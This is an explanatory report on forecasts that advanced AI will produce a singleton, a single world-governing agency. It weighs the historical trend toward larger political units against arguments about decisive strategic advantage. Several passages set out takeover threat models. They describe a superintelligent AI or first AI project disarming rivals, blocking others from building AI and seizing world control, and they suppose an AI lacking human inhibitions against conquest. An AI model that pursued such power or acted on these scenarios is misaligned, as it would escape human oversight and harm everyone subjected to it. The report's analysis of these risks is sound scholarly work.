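# The historical trend toward larger political units in forecasts of an AI singleton

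## What a singleton is and what the forecasts claim

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. *What is a Singleton?*, a short note by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), sets out the idea, expanding on informal remarks he published in 2002. He took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member. Some writers on artificial intelligence now forecast that advanced AI will lead to a singleton. Part of their case is historical. People once lived in small bands and now live in states, two of which have more than a billion inhabitants each. States have in turn formed alliances and international bodies, so a single agency over everything can look like the last step in the same trend. The rest of the case concerns what AI might do and does not depend on the historical trend.

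The word "singleton" has a broader meaning than most readers expect, and the forecasts use it for several different claims. This makes it harder than it seems to judge how much the history adds to them.

### Bostrom's definition

According to Bostrom, a singleton could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It could also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Because a singleton needs both powers, an empire that taxes everyone within reach but could still fall to a rebellion would not be one. Neither would a league that no outsider could attack but whose members keep their own taxes and borders.

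On the separate question of how long a singleton would last, Bostrom says only that it might be permanent if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop internal challenges before they arise.

Within these limits the concept is very broad. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton. So could a superintelligent machine, one whose intellect far exceeds any human's, if no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom also includes a human mind that someone has copied onto a computer and enhanced until it takes over the world.

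A singleton in Bostrom's sense does not need a ruler. One of his examples is a moral code that tells its followers to favor other followers. Once enough agents follow the code and can monitor one another and punish violations, holdouts do better by joining, and the code may become universal. If it is also detailed enough to steer all of world society toward common goals, Bostrom counts it as a singleton. He says the same of a world in which all advanced cultures happen to converge on the same basic values, because those values and everyone who holds them then make up an "agency" in his broad sense.

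A singleton also doesn't have to run everything. It could contain many kinds of independent agents with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions so discreetly that its inhabitants hardly noticed it. But in *Singleton*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues point out that a singleton need not support a civilization and may destroy the existing one when it comes to power.

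According to Bostrom, all these cases share the ability to solve global coordination problems. In a costly arms race, for example, every side might gain from stopping, yet no side can make the others stop. Pablo, who created the Effective Altruism Forum wiki's entry on the subject, puts the requirement another way, saying that humanity is a singleton if it behaves roughly like a coherent agent.

Because a singleton could be a republic, a tyrant, a machine or a shared morality, a forecast of a singleton is more likely to be right than a forecast of any one of these, but it tells us less. The history of bands, chiefdoms and states is about people organizing under governments, so it bears most directly on singletons that are governments. Its implications for a universal moral code, or for a machine that takes control in a few weeks, are much less clear.

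### World states and the United Nations

A world state, a single government over all of humanity, is therefore only one kind of singleton among many. Even a government of the whole Earth could fall short. Bostrom would not call it a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilization lay within its reach. (Several singletons could exist in one universe, provided they were too far apart to affect one another.)

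The United Nations does not have the control Bostrom describes, though its nearly universal membership makes it the obvious candidate for a world state in the making. It tells visitors to its New York headquarters that it is "not a world government". It cannot be said to control taxation, Bostrom's first example, because it imposes no taxes. The nearest it came to his second, allocating territory, was the Trusteeship Council, which supervised the administration of 11 former colonies and dependent territories. All of them had attained independence by 1994, and the council suspended its work.

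The Security Council looks more promising, since member states are obliged to carry out its decisions. But a resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto it. The Council therefore cannot order action against any of these five states without that state's consent. The UN also has no standing army and relies on member states for peacekeepers. CFR Education, which publishes teaching material on world affairs, adds that major powers can bypass the Council or ignore its decisions. The UN cannot prevent threats to its own supremacy because it has none, and its member states make all major decisions about its work, according to UN Geneva, its Swiss office.

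Bostrom describes the UN and its predecessor, the League of Nations, as the most ambitious attempts so far at world government, though only at "limited forms" of it. His later book, *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014), describes what a UN with the missing powers might have looked like. It would have had no vetoes, a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and a mandate to stop any country from building its own. The United States proposed a similar arrangement in 1946, in the Baruch plan. An international agency would have controlled uranium and thorium mining and nuclear technology, and the permanent members of the Security Council would have given up their vetoes on matters related to nuclear weapons. Stalin refused because he saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies.

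The UN differs from a singleton in how much power it has, and adding members would not reduce that difference. Anyone who counts the UN as the latest stage in a trend that began with hunter-gatherer bands has to specify whether the trend is in how many people belong to a political body or in how much that body can make them do.

### Terms from the debate about AI

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. Whether a lead is large enough depends on the holder's circumstances. *Decisive strategic advantage*, another entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a technology that would have been sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be today.

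Anyone who forecasts that a technical lead will produce a singleton has to explain both how someone would get the lead and why they would use it to subdue everyone else. Bostrom thinks that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or been in a position to get one, between its first atomic bomb in 1945 and the Soviet one in 1949, but no singleton followed.

An *intelligence explosion* is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that capability rises very fast. Bostrom writes the rate of improvement as a ratio,

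dI/dt = O / R,

where I is the system's intelligence, O ("optimization power") is the quality-weighted effort going into improving it, and R ("recalcitrance") is how strongly the system resists improvement. While humans supply most of the effort, a cleverer system adds little to O. Once the system supplies most of it, each gain in intelligence increases the effort behind the next gain. How fast things then go depends heavily on R, and Bostrom concedes that nobody yet knows how R would behave around the human level.

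A *multipolar outcome* is a world in which several independent powers remain after the arrival of advanced AI. Such a world may only be a stage on the way to a singleton. Bostrom imagines rival powers setting up an outside agency to enforce treaties on their vital security interests. The agency would have to be able to overpower any signatory that broke the terms, which would in effect make it a singleton created by agreement. He also allows that the powers might never agree and might keep fighting indefinitely, in which case a singleton may never form.

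### Three claims under one name

People who say they expect a singleton can mean quite different things. The most modest version is Bostrom's singleton hypothesis, that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. The hypothesis sets no date and does not require that humans form the singleton or that AI play any part. Bostrom calls the question open and thinks the hypothesis is "more likely true than not".

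A bolder forecast, which this report calls the AI claim, is that advanced AI will bring about a singleton, whether by conquest, by treaty or through the slow growth of one power. The boldest forecast, the first-project claim, is that the first project to build advanced AI, or the AI it builds, will become the singleton.

Assuming that somebody does build advanced AI, each bolder claim implies the more modest ones, so the probabilities have to fall in order:

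P(first project becomes one) ≤ P(AI brings one about) ≤ P(one forms eventually).

Bostrom's "more likely than not" applies to the last of these. Quoting it as better-than-even odds that the leading AI laboratory will rule the world would be a misreading, since the two probabilities can differ greatly without contradiction.

The claims also need different evidence. Growth in the size of political units over thousands of years could support the singleton hypothesis, which is about direction, not timing or cause. That growth could not, on its own, support the AI claim, because every past step happened without AI, and even if the trend continued, it might reach its end through trade and treaties long after AI had become ordinary. The AI claim needs evidence about what AI changes, such as how much it costs a government to watch its subjects or how well rivals can check that a treaty partner is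 keeping its word. Such evidence may show that one agency could hold the world together without showing which agency it would be. The first-project claim needs evidence about how quickly the front-runner pulls away, how soon others can copy it, and whether it would press its advantage.

An objection can therefore weaken one claim without weakening another. If rivals always catch up within a few months, the first-project claim becomes much less plausible, but the AI claim could still come true through a treaty among equals. If political integration stalled decades ago, the singleton hypothesis loses some of its support, but the first-project claim is hardly affected, since a project with overwhelming technology could presumably subdue the world's states whether there were ten or two hundred.

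The singleton hypothesis sets no date, so no century of divided power can refute it. Perhaps only extinction without a successor could, or the spread through space of independent powers that could never subdue one another. That the world is still divided is therefore little evidence against the hypothesis. Its supporters ought to be uneasy about this, because even if the hypothesis is true, very little follows about the next fifty years.

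### Three jobs for a trend

In this report, "the integration trend" means the apparent long-run growth in the scale of political units, from bands to states and international bodies, and "the trend argument" means the inference from that trend to a future singleton. A writer can mention the trend without making the argument. Writers can use the trend in at least three ways: as a premise that the conclusion depends on, as added support for a conclusion they reached by another route, or as an illustration that helps readers picture the conclusion without supporting it.

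*Superintelligence* opens with a trend that clearly serves as an illustration, though the trend is economic. Bostrom reports the economist Robin Hanson's estimates of how long the world economy took to double in size: 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, 909 years in farming society, and 6.3 years in industrial society. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. Bostrom immediately says that he places little weight on this calculation, because the case for taking machine intelligence seriously does not need extrapolation from past growth. The book's argument would therefore be unaffected even if Hanson's figures were badly wrong. If Bostrom had argued that a faster mode of growth is coming because there have already been two such jumps, the figures would have been a premise, and an error in them would have seriously weakened his argument.

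One way to test what role the trend plays in a forecast is to ask how far the forecaster's confidence should fall without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster puts the chance of a singleton at 60 percent. If it should drop to 20 percent without the trend, the trend was a premise. If it should drop only to 50, the trend was support, and if it should not drop at all, the trend was an illustration. Support is the awkward case because it is easy to count the same evidence twice. For example, a forecaster may argue that better communications make large states easier to govern, and then add that states have been getting larger. If better communications are the reason they got larger, the second point mostly repeats the first.

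Writers on the subject take four main views. Some hold that history points toward a singleton, and that the step from today's states and international bodies to one agency would continue a very old pattern. Others think that a decisive lead in AI is enough to produce one, whatever political units did in the past. A third group expects AI to remove the limits on the size of political units, such as the difficulty of keeping officials loyal. Superorganisms, groups of digital agents all fully committed to one common goal, are one way this could happen. A fourth group expects power to stay divided because diffusion, the spread of a technology by copying, trade, publication or theft, will keep any one power from getting far enough ahead.

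## The view that history points toward a singleton

Bostrom makes the historical case for a singleton in two sentences. He observes that people have organized themselves at higher and higher levels. Hunter-gatherers lived in bands, and chiefdoms, then city-states, then nation states came later. Today there are also alliances within regions, organizations that span many countries, and several forms of international governance. He argues that extrapolating this trend points to a singleton. This is the first reason he offers for judging the singleton hypothesis "more likely true than not", but he gives no figures for the trend and doesn't say how much of his confidence comes from it.

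He describes a trend in levels of organization, not in territory or population. This makes the list easy to extend to the present, because an alliance or a trade body counts as a new level even though its members are still separate states.

### Bostrom's other reasons

The rest of Bostrom's case is mostly about the future. He expects surveillance (including reliable lie detection), mind control, better communications and AI to make a singleton easier to form. A government that could tell whether its officials were lying could presumably hold distant provinces more easily. Cryptography could have the opposite effect, especially as more of life and the economy moves online. Bostrom thinks it would mainly hinder singletons that rely on strong central control, so it might be less of an obstacle to a singleton that consisted of a shared moral code.

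Bostrom also suggests that a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology (the still hypothetical construction of materials and machines atom by atom) might give one agency a decisive lead over the rest. The agency could use that lead to stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies its security depended on.

People might also come to want a singleton. It could prevent arms races, as well as a race to colonize space, which a model by Robin Hanson suggests would burn up resources that everyone shares. It could also prevent the extreme inequality that would follow if one state or small group gained a decisive technology and used it against everyone else. Bostrom admits that the group might then become a singleton itself, but he thinks one created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. If such problems became more prominent, support for a singleton could grow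 gradually. A catastrophe, such as a war with weapons of mass destruction, could speed this up. Bostrom points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations grew directly out of world wars.

People might also decide that a singleton is a bad idea. If a state ruins its economy today, other states can overtake it, its people can emigrate, and reformers can point to better-run countries. None of these protections would work inside a bad singleton, so a mistake at the top would harm the whole civilization. Bostrom allows that if the costs and risks outweigh the benefits, "enlightened resistance" may make a singleton less likely.

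A singleton might be permanent, in which case the world would only have to become one once, though this doesn't help a singleton to form.

Written out as premises, the whole case looks like this:

1. People have organized themselves at higher and higher levels over the course of history. (Historical.)
2. Whatever caused this will keep operating until there is a single agency at the highest level. (A prediction from history.)
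3. New technologies for watching, persuading and coordinating people will make a singleton easier to form, and cryptography will not cancel out their effect. (Not historical.)
4. An agency with a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology could stop everyone else from catching up. (Not historical.)
5. Problems that only a singleton can solve will become more prominent, and support for one will outgrow the resistance. (Not historical.)
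6. Catastrophes increase that support, as the world wars did for the League and the UN. (Historical.)
7. A singleton might be permanent once it formed. (Not historical.)

So the singleton hypothesis is probably true.

The trend argument consists of premises 1 and 2. Bostrom states the first and leaves the second implicit. He doesn't explain what caused the trend, which is a serious gap. A child's height rises steadily between the ages of two and twelve, and we know not to extend the line to age forty only because we know something about how children grow. Similarly, if we knew under what conditions political units grow, we could check whether those conditions still hold. We might also be able to explain the exceptions, such as the breakup of empires, which a bare extrapolation can only treat as noise.

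Bostrom's footnote to the trend cites *Nonzero*, a 1999 book by the science writer Robert Wright, which offers an explanation of this kind.

### Wright's mechanism: gains that nobody can get alone

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, whatever one player wins, another loses. In a non-zero-sum game, the players can all gain or all lose together. Wright argues that history has a direction because people keep finding new non-zero-sum games and building the institutions they need to play them well. A review from the Independent Institute summarizes his thesis as the claim that complexity grows as situations accumulate in which cooperation benefits everyone involved. The reviewer also complains that Wright says little about game theory itself.

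Suppose two farming villages share a flood plain, and each harvests 10 units of grain a year. Maintaining a levee would take 6 units of labor a year and would save each village 5 units of grain. A village that maintained it alone would spend 6 to save 5 and end up with 9. If the villages split the work, each spends 3 to save 5 and ends up with 12. A village that leaves all the work to its neighbor ends up with 15. In each cell below, the upstream village's result comes first.

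| | Downstream village helps | Downstream village refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Upstream village helps** | 12, 12 | 9, 15 |
| **Upstream village refuses** | 15, 9 | 10, 10 |

Both villages would be better off with the levee, but each does better by refusing to help, whatever the other does. If the other helps, refusing yields 15 instead of 12, and if the other refuses, it yields 10 instead of 9. So neither helps, and both stay at 10.

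Now suppose an authority over both villages imposes a fine of 4 units on any village that refuses to help. Refusing then brings 11 if the other village helps and 6 if it doesn't, while helping still brings 12 or 9, so both villages help. But the authority has to pay people such as messengers, inspectors and fine collectors. If this costs each village 3 units, each ends up with 9 and would have done better to stay independent. If roads and writing cut the cost to 1 unit, each ends up with 11 and is better off under a common government.

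Technology can therefore enlarge political units without anyone wanting a larger unit for its own sake. It makes cooperation with more distant people worthwhile and creates new things to cooperate on. Wright adds in *Nonzero* that a society has to adopt new technologies and take the gains from cooperation they offer to stay strong. Villages with a levee will outgrow villages without one, which will have to copy them or risk falling under their control.

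Wright also says that cooperation can fail because people will turn down an unfair bargain even when refusing leaves them worse off. He reports that evolutionary psychologists usually explain this by arguing that a reputation for tolerating exploitation used to invite more of it. In the example, the levee creates a surplus of 4 units over what the villages had before. If the upstream village demanded nearly all of it, its neighbor might choose to live with the floods instead.

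Wright's mechanism gives a good reason to expect more cooperation over larger areas, but it doesn't explain why the cooperation would have to end in one authority that nobody can defy. According to the book's website, which Rule (2008) quotes in *Game theory and human destiny*, Wright thinks today's interdependent global society was not quite inevitable but "so probable as to inspire wonder". The Wilson Quarterly's *Evolution's Hidden Purpose* describes the destination as higher levels of cooperation on a planetary scale, and Publishers Weekly's *Nonzero the Logic of Human Destiny* describes it as a world in which greed and hatred are no longer useful. Neither of these requires a single decision-making agency. Even the two villages could manage without a government if they expected to be neighbors for decades, since each could punish a refusal this year by refusing next year.

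### Wendt's case for a world state

The international relations theorist Alexander Wendt has made the fullest attempt to explain that last step. In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), he argues that a system of independent states is unstable and will keep changing until it becomes a world state. He guesses that this will take 100 to 200 years, though his argument doesn't depend on the date. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in *Ethics & International Affairs*, described the idea as returning to the mainstream and Wendt as perhaps the most influential American theorist of international relations.

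Wendt defines a world state as an organization with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence worldwide. It could be quite decentralized. Countries could keep their own armies, as long as some common procedure could command and enforce a joint response to threats, and he thinks a completed European Union would qualify if it covered the globe. In a later talk, *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, Wendt (2015) says that taxation, education and culture could all stay with individual countries. This makes his conclusion easier to accept but weakens its connection to Bostrom's, because a world state that left taxation to its members might not be a singleton.

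Wendt cites an estimate that the world once had 600,000 independent political communities and now has about 200, and he calls this evidence of some kind of developmental process. He is clear that the trend is not enough for him, because a forecast that extends past regularities holds only while the conditions behind them last. To make a stronger claim, he offers a teleological explanation, which explains a process by the end state it moves toward. A puppy becomes a dog without trying to, because of how its body constrains its growth. Wendt thinks the structure of the international system similarly pushes states toward a world state, whether or not anyone intends it.

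In Wendt's account, war drives much of the trend toward larger political units. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that individuals should submit to a common power because even the weakest can kill the strongest. States were harder to destroy, so the argument didn't apply to them. Wendt takes from the political scientist Daniel Deudney the idea that nuclear weapons and missiles have changed this, since one quick attack can now destroy a state. Deudney treats new weapons as coming from outside the system of states and claims only that integration is probable. Wendt replies that the system itself produces the weapons. States with no one to protect them have to arm, a technological lead may win a war, and rivals must copy the leader or risk destruction. Each round of this competition makes war more destructive, so states must be larger to protect their people.

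Even so, Wendt doesn't think fear of war can produce a world state by itself. Nuclear powers can deter one another and may prefer a standoff to giving up their sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War. Hobbes is also better at explaining why people should obey an existing government than how they could trust one another enough to create it. The two villages had the same problem, since somebody had to set up the authority before anyone could rely on its fines.

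Wendt's solution, following the philosopher Hegel, is that people want recognition as well as safety, both as individuals and as members of groups. To be recognized is to be accepted by others as having a legitimate standing that limits how they may treat you. Unequal recognition doesn't last, partly because the people at the bottom resist and partly because it fails to satisfy those at the top. A master gets little from the esteem of a slave whose opinion he considers worthless. But when two parties recognize each other as equals, they begin to see themselves as members of one group, and Wendt thinks this gradually gives them the trust that fear alone could not.

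He combines war and recognition into a sequence of five stages.

| Stage | What states accept | Why it doesn't last |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | Nothing. They treat one another as enemies and may conquer one another. | Conquered peoples revolt, or equal rivals wear each other out and agree to recognize each other. |
| Society of states | Each state's right to exist. Limited wars, for territory for example, are still legitimate. | Weapons make even limited wars too costly, and people object to dying in them. |
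| World society | Settling disputes without violence. Recognition extends to foreign individuals. | Nobody has to help the victim if one state turns aggressive. |
| Collective security | Defending any member under attack. | Any state may still withdraw, rearm and decide for itself whom to kill. |
| World state | A common authority over organized violence. | Wendt claims that it does last. |

States can skip stages or slide backward. Wendt claims only that a slide is temporary, because the earlier stages are unstable too. He argues that even if the Axis powers had conquered the world in the 1940s, their subjects would eventually have broken away, or the conquerors would have had to recognize them as equals, which would have made the empire a true world state.

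The last step, making collective security binding, is the hardest to believe, since the system would already have given states most of what they want. Wendt's main argument is that recognition one can withdraw at will is really charity, and those who depend on it will keep pressing for something enforceable. This explains why weak states would want a binding system better than why strong ones would, and he concedes that the great powers are probably the greatest obstacle. He expects them to give way as destructive weapons spread to small states and groups that can then threaten them, and as smaller powers unite to balance against them. That is possible, but a great power might also respond to such threats by arming more heavily and trusting others less.

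Wendt also argues that a world state would be stable, meaning that nothing internal would be bound to destroy it, though an outside shock still could. A despotic world state would fail this test, because its subjects would go on struggling for recognition. Nationalism greatly increased the number of states in the twentieth century through decolonization, but Wendt counts this as evidence in his favor. In 1945 most people lived in empires that didn't treat them as full subjects, and he thinks they had to win recognition as nations before they could freely join anything larger. With no other states left to recognize a world state, he says its own members would do so, and it could define itself against the age of wars before it, much as modern Germany defines itself against the Nazi state.

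Bostrom's singleton would last by using security technology to stop every challenge, while Wendt's world state would last because its members had no strong reason to challenge it. For Wendt, a world empire that relied on force would only be a stage on the way to that state. But if Bostrom is right about what security technology could do, such an empire might last, and Wendt's sequence could end much worse than he expects.

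### Is it inevitable?

Wendt helped found constructivism, the school of international relations which holds that states' identities and interests come from shared ideas and can therefore change. In a well-known 1992 article, he argued that anarchy is what states make of it. In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, the political scientist Shannon (2005) objects that Wendt now treats a world state as inevitable. Shannon argues that Wendt both relies on human agency and neglects it, because the struggle for recognition needs people who make choices, yet the outcome is supposed to be the same whatever they choose. For a constructivist, Shannon says, history can move forward or backward, and a world state is possible but not inevitable. He also thinks that talk of inevitability draws attention away from the more useful question of what conditions would make a world state possible.

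Wendt replied to Shannon in the same issue of the journal, saying that teleological thinking makes people more aware of how their everyday choices contribute, or fail to contribute, to the system's end state. He adds that it gives them hope that a world state will one day exist, and supports the belief that collectives, like individuals, can decide their own fate. He had already argued in 2003 that people choose among many routes to a world state and affect how soon it arrives.

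The reply shows that choices can matter in Wendt's theory, but it doesn't answer Shannon's main point. If people can decide their collective fate, they can presumably keep deciding against a world state. Wendt needs to explain why such refusals must eventually fail, and his only explanation is that every alternative is unstable.

The reviewer Keeley, in *To the Pacific?*, goes after exactly that. He suggests that without the comparison to a growing organism, Wendt's theory comes down to a claim about probabilities. A world state is easier to get into than out of, so given enough time we will end up in one. With invented numbers, suppose that a world state has a 1 percent chance of forming in any century and never falls. The chance that one has formed after 100 centuries is

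1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent,

and it approaches certainty as time goes on. This version of the argument has real force, and it doesn't need any mysterious pull from the future. It would also work for Bostrom's singleton, if a singleton really would be permanent.

But Keeley points out that the world might get stuck in some other arrangement on the way and be unable to leave it. The comparison with embryos also ignores the fact that some of them die. Suppose there is a further 1 percent chance in each century that humanity either dies out or settles permanently into a divided world. The chance that a world state ever forms is then

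0.01 / (0.01 + 0.01) = 50 percent,

however long we wait. Keeley adds that the system might swing back and forth between world states and anarchy. That would refute Wendt's claim about the end state, though not Bostrom's hypothesis, which requires only that a singleton form at some point. And he doubts that any evidence could count against Wendt's theory, because its defenders can always say that we haven't waited long enough. Wendt concedes that none of the evidence available from "inside history" will be decisive, but he proposes some partial tests, such as whether the same logic explains how existing states formed and whether computer simulations produce the predicted result.

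By 2015 Wendt had changed part of the argument. In his talk he still calls a world state inevitable, but he now thinks the moral case for one is an essential part of the explanation. He argues that liberal principles give everyone a right to move freely and a right not to suffer arbitrary killing, and that democratic principles make power answerable to the people it affects. Sovereign states violate these principles when they close their borders or bomb foreigners who have no say in the decision. A world of liberal democracies would therefore be at odds with its own principles until it created a common authority. This moves partway toward Shannon's view, since people's judgments about what is right now help to bring the world state about. In 2003 Wendt left open whether his theory required democracy within states, but the last step now depends on liberal democracy spreading to the whole world,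 which he assumes and does not prove.

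## The view that a decisive lead in AI is enough

One argument for an AI singleton does not depend on the historical growth of political units. On this argument, some project will get far enough ahead in AI to overpower everyone else, and will then use that power to stay ahead permanently. Bostrom develops this argument in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*. If it succeeds, it supports the first-project claim.

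### How a lead becomes decisive

The value of a lead depends on the speed of what Bostrom calls the takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far more capable than humans. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and perhaps none will be far enough ahead to dominate the rest. A takeoff of moderate speed could lead to either outcome.

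Bostrom estimates the usual length of a lead from six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build. The runner-up was 49 months behind on the fission bomb, 60 months behind on missiles with several separately aimed warheads, and only one month behind on putting a person into space. Leads like these are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. But six technologies are a small sample, and software may be easier to copy than weapons and rockets.

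A lead can be decisive even if the takeoffs overlap. In Bostrom's example, a project takes nine months to reach the crossover, the point at which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone outside it does, and another three months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead reaches strong superintelligence when its rival is still three months short of the crossover, so the leader has no serious competitor for at least those three months.

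A simple formula shows how much the speed matters. If two projects double their capability at the same steady rate, then

capability ratio = 2^(lead / doubling time).

A four-month lead gives a larger advantage in capability when progress is faster. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is twice as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is 16 times as capable, and if it doubles every two weeks, about 400 times as capable.

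The formula assumes that the follower copies nothing and that growth continues. With a two-week doubling time, the lead reaches a factor of 400 only if the fast growth lasts at least four months. If it stopped after two months, the leader would be at most about 20 times ahead, and the follower would then catch up. Being 400 times as capable at some task also doesn't make anyone 400 times as powerful.

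In practice the doubling time would probably change. Bostrom gives a model in which capability doubles every 18 months until the crossover, then doubles again in 7.5 months and keeps accelerating. In this model, a project with a four-month lead is about 1.2 times as capable as its rival at the crossover, 1.8 times as capable a year later, and more than 5 times as capable 17 months after the crossover. The model breaks down at 18 months after the crossover, when capability becomes infinite, and Bostrom offers it only as an illustration. It still shows how a lead that looked harmless for years could become dangerous within a few weeks.

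Diffusion works against a decisive lead, because followers can copy the leader's ideas. Bostrom replies that copying may get harder as the gap widens, since a project that is too far behind may not be able to use what it steals. A leading AI might also keep secrets better than any company, because its parts would share its goals and it would have no unhappy employees for a rival to bribe. But until AI systems do most of the work, a leading project has to trust its human staff to keep its secrets.

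### Whether the holder would use it

The United States did not turn its early nuclear monopoly into a singleton, so Bostrom has to explain why a future holder of a decisive advantage would act differently. He lists several reasons people hold back. States rarely risk everything they have for a chance at much more territory. People often refuse to do certain things whatever the benefits, and they know that revolutions seldom turn out as promised.

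Conspirators also have to worry about each other. Suppose 60 members of a group of 100 seize power and disenfranchise the other 40. Nothing then stops 35 of the 60 from doing the same to the other 25, and 20 of those 35 from doing it again. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to leave the existing rules alone.

A superintelligent AI might have none of these inhibitions. It might value each additional resource as much as the last, understand the likely results of a takeover better than any human government could, and have no internal factions. Bostrom also points out that a large enough lead would make conquest much easier for humans. A country that could disarm all others at the press of a button, without killing anyone, would be more tempted than the United States was when the only method was nuclear war.

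This shows that a future holder would be more likely to use its advantage than the United States was, but not that it would probably do so. As Bostrom says, an AI need not share human caution, but it might if its developers had managed to make it cautious. If the holder is a group of people, they could still quarrel, however good their technology is.

### A second chance for the leader

Even if the takeoff is slow enough for several powers to come through it, one of them could still gain a decisive lead afterwards. In chapter 11, Bostrom imagines two projects that both become superintelligent, one a few days ahead, with neither able to dominate the other. But AI systems now do the research, perhaps thousands or millions of times faster than humans could, so a further breakthrough, such as a better kind of AI or a new weapon, might take only days, hours or minutes. In this "second transition",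 the few days' lead could become decisive.

By the same formula, a three-day lead makes the leader about 1.2 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every two weeks, 8 times if it doubles every day, and about 4,000 times if it doubles every six hours.

Bostrom cautions that the effect disappears if diffusion speeds up as much as development does. If development becomes 100 times faster, a doubling time of four months shrinks to about 30 hours. But if rivals also copy 100 times faster, a four-month lead shrinks to about 30 hours too, and the leader is still only twice as capable. The leader's advantage therefore depends on how fast the breakthrough unfolds compared with everything else going on at the time.

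Bostrom thinks the leader would also be more likely to use an advantage gained this way. Digital decision-makers could keep backup copies of themselves, so the threat of losing nine-tenths of their population in a counterattack might not deter them much. He remarks in passing that a singleton formed at this stage would continue the trend toward integration, but the mechanism doesn't depend on that trend.

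### A project that becomes a world government

*AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) might come to rule the world without setting out to. AGI is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.

The note begins by assuming that developers can make an AGI behave as they intend. Somebody then has to decide what the AGI should do when its written principles are unclear, and who may change them. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would then control the AGI and any later systems by default.

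A large intelligence explosion follows and soon gives the project superintelligence, which nobody else has. The project might be able to automate more than 99 percent of the economy, raise an army very quickly and disarm every other military power without bloodshed. It could also stop others from building superintelligence, by sabotage, persuasion or force. Unless somebody restrained it quickly, it would effectively have a decisive strategic advantage. It would give power back, for example by publishing its models or handing them to political leaders, only if it chose to. For this reason Forethought calls the project a *de facto* world government.

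How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how concentrated it is, meaning how far the project can manage without outsiders. In the formula, speed sets the doubling time and duration sets the number of doublings. Concentration affects whether the lead survives, since a project that depends on foreign chips has to share some of its gains or risk losing its supplies. Forethought doesn't claim to know any of the three, but says we can't rule out an explosion that is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated. That is a reason to take the scenario seriously, but it doesn't make it probable.

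Who runs the project also matters. Forethought considers a private company the least likely to become a world government, because the company's own government starts with far more hard power, can watch what the company is doing, and can take it over, or threaten to, once it looks too strong. No government has the same control over another country's national project, but other countries could still demand access to its AI by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips. These threats would be weaker against a coalition of countries, which would have more military power and fewer potential enemies, and might control the whole chip supply chain.

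Forethought tentatively concludes that the prospect of a world government makes it more desirable for a coalition of democracies to build the first AGI, under temporary rules that its members must later renegotiate. Each member's share of the votes should be fixed in advance, because a country could otherwise gain votes by creating huge numbers of digital citizens.

The argument does not rely on the integration trend, and Forethought describes the note as closer to work in progress than its usual publications are. The argument's weakest step is from having the power to decide the world's future to actually governing the world. A project that published its models would have made a major decision about the world's future, but afterward it might have no more control than anyone else. To become a singleton, the project would have to want to keep its power, and its board would have to stay united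 while it did so.

### Whether a slow takeoff could be enough

Most of these scenarios assume that AI improves very quickly. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, argued that even a slow takeoff could give one project a decisive advantage. He restated the argument and withdrew part of it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021).

He used a slow or "soft" takeoff to mean something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thinks that since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in technology could probably have conquered the world. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between 3 years and about 4 months should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology today, so a project that kept its lead for a few years by hoarding its discoveries might be able to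 take over.

Commenters objected that hoarding would not work, because companies sell their technology to pay for more research, and a project that sells nothing should fall behind. Kokotajlo answered that investors often support unprofitable AI companies for years. But in an economy growing that fast, this year's rich investors might be too poor to matter three years later. He then suggested that a government could tax the booming economy and spend the money on a secret project, which is a better answer, though it only helps projects backed by a state. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose picture of a slow takeoff Kokotajlo was using, agreed that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could.

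Hoffman's *Paths to singleton* distinguishes two possibilities behind this dispute. If selling algorithms as soon as they are ready is the most profitable strategy, anyone with money can buy what the leader has, and power will probably stay divided. If most progress is specific to one project and not for sale, the leader might eventually stop maximizing its income and put all its resources into improving its own AI. Even then, Hoffman says, rivals might catch up through leaks, or by renting the leader's AI and using it to build their own.

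Kokotajlo changed his mind when he realized he had made a different mistake, confusing a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a project has 100 secret ideas and its rivals discover 100 ideas a year, it is a year ahead. If everyone starts discovering ideas ten times faster, the same 100 ideas put it only about five weeks ahead, and it needs 1,000 to stay a year ahead. Leads in time therefore shrink as general progress speeds up, unless the leader produces a large share of that progress. Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, but he still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a head start.

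He was also uneasy about the correction because it seemed to conflict with his view that power has become more and more concentrated throughout history. He used this historical trend as a reason to doubt his model, not as a premise of the argument.

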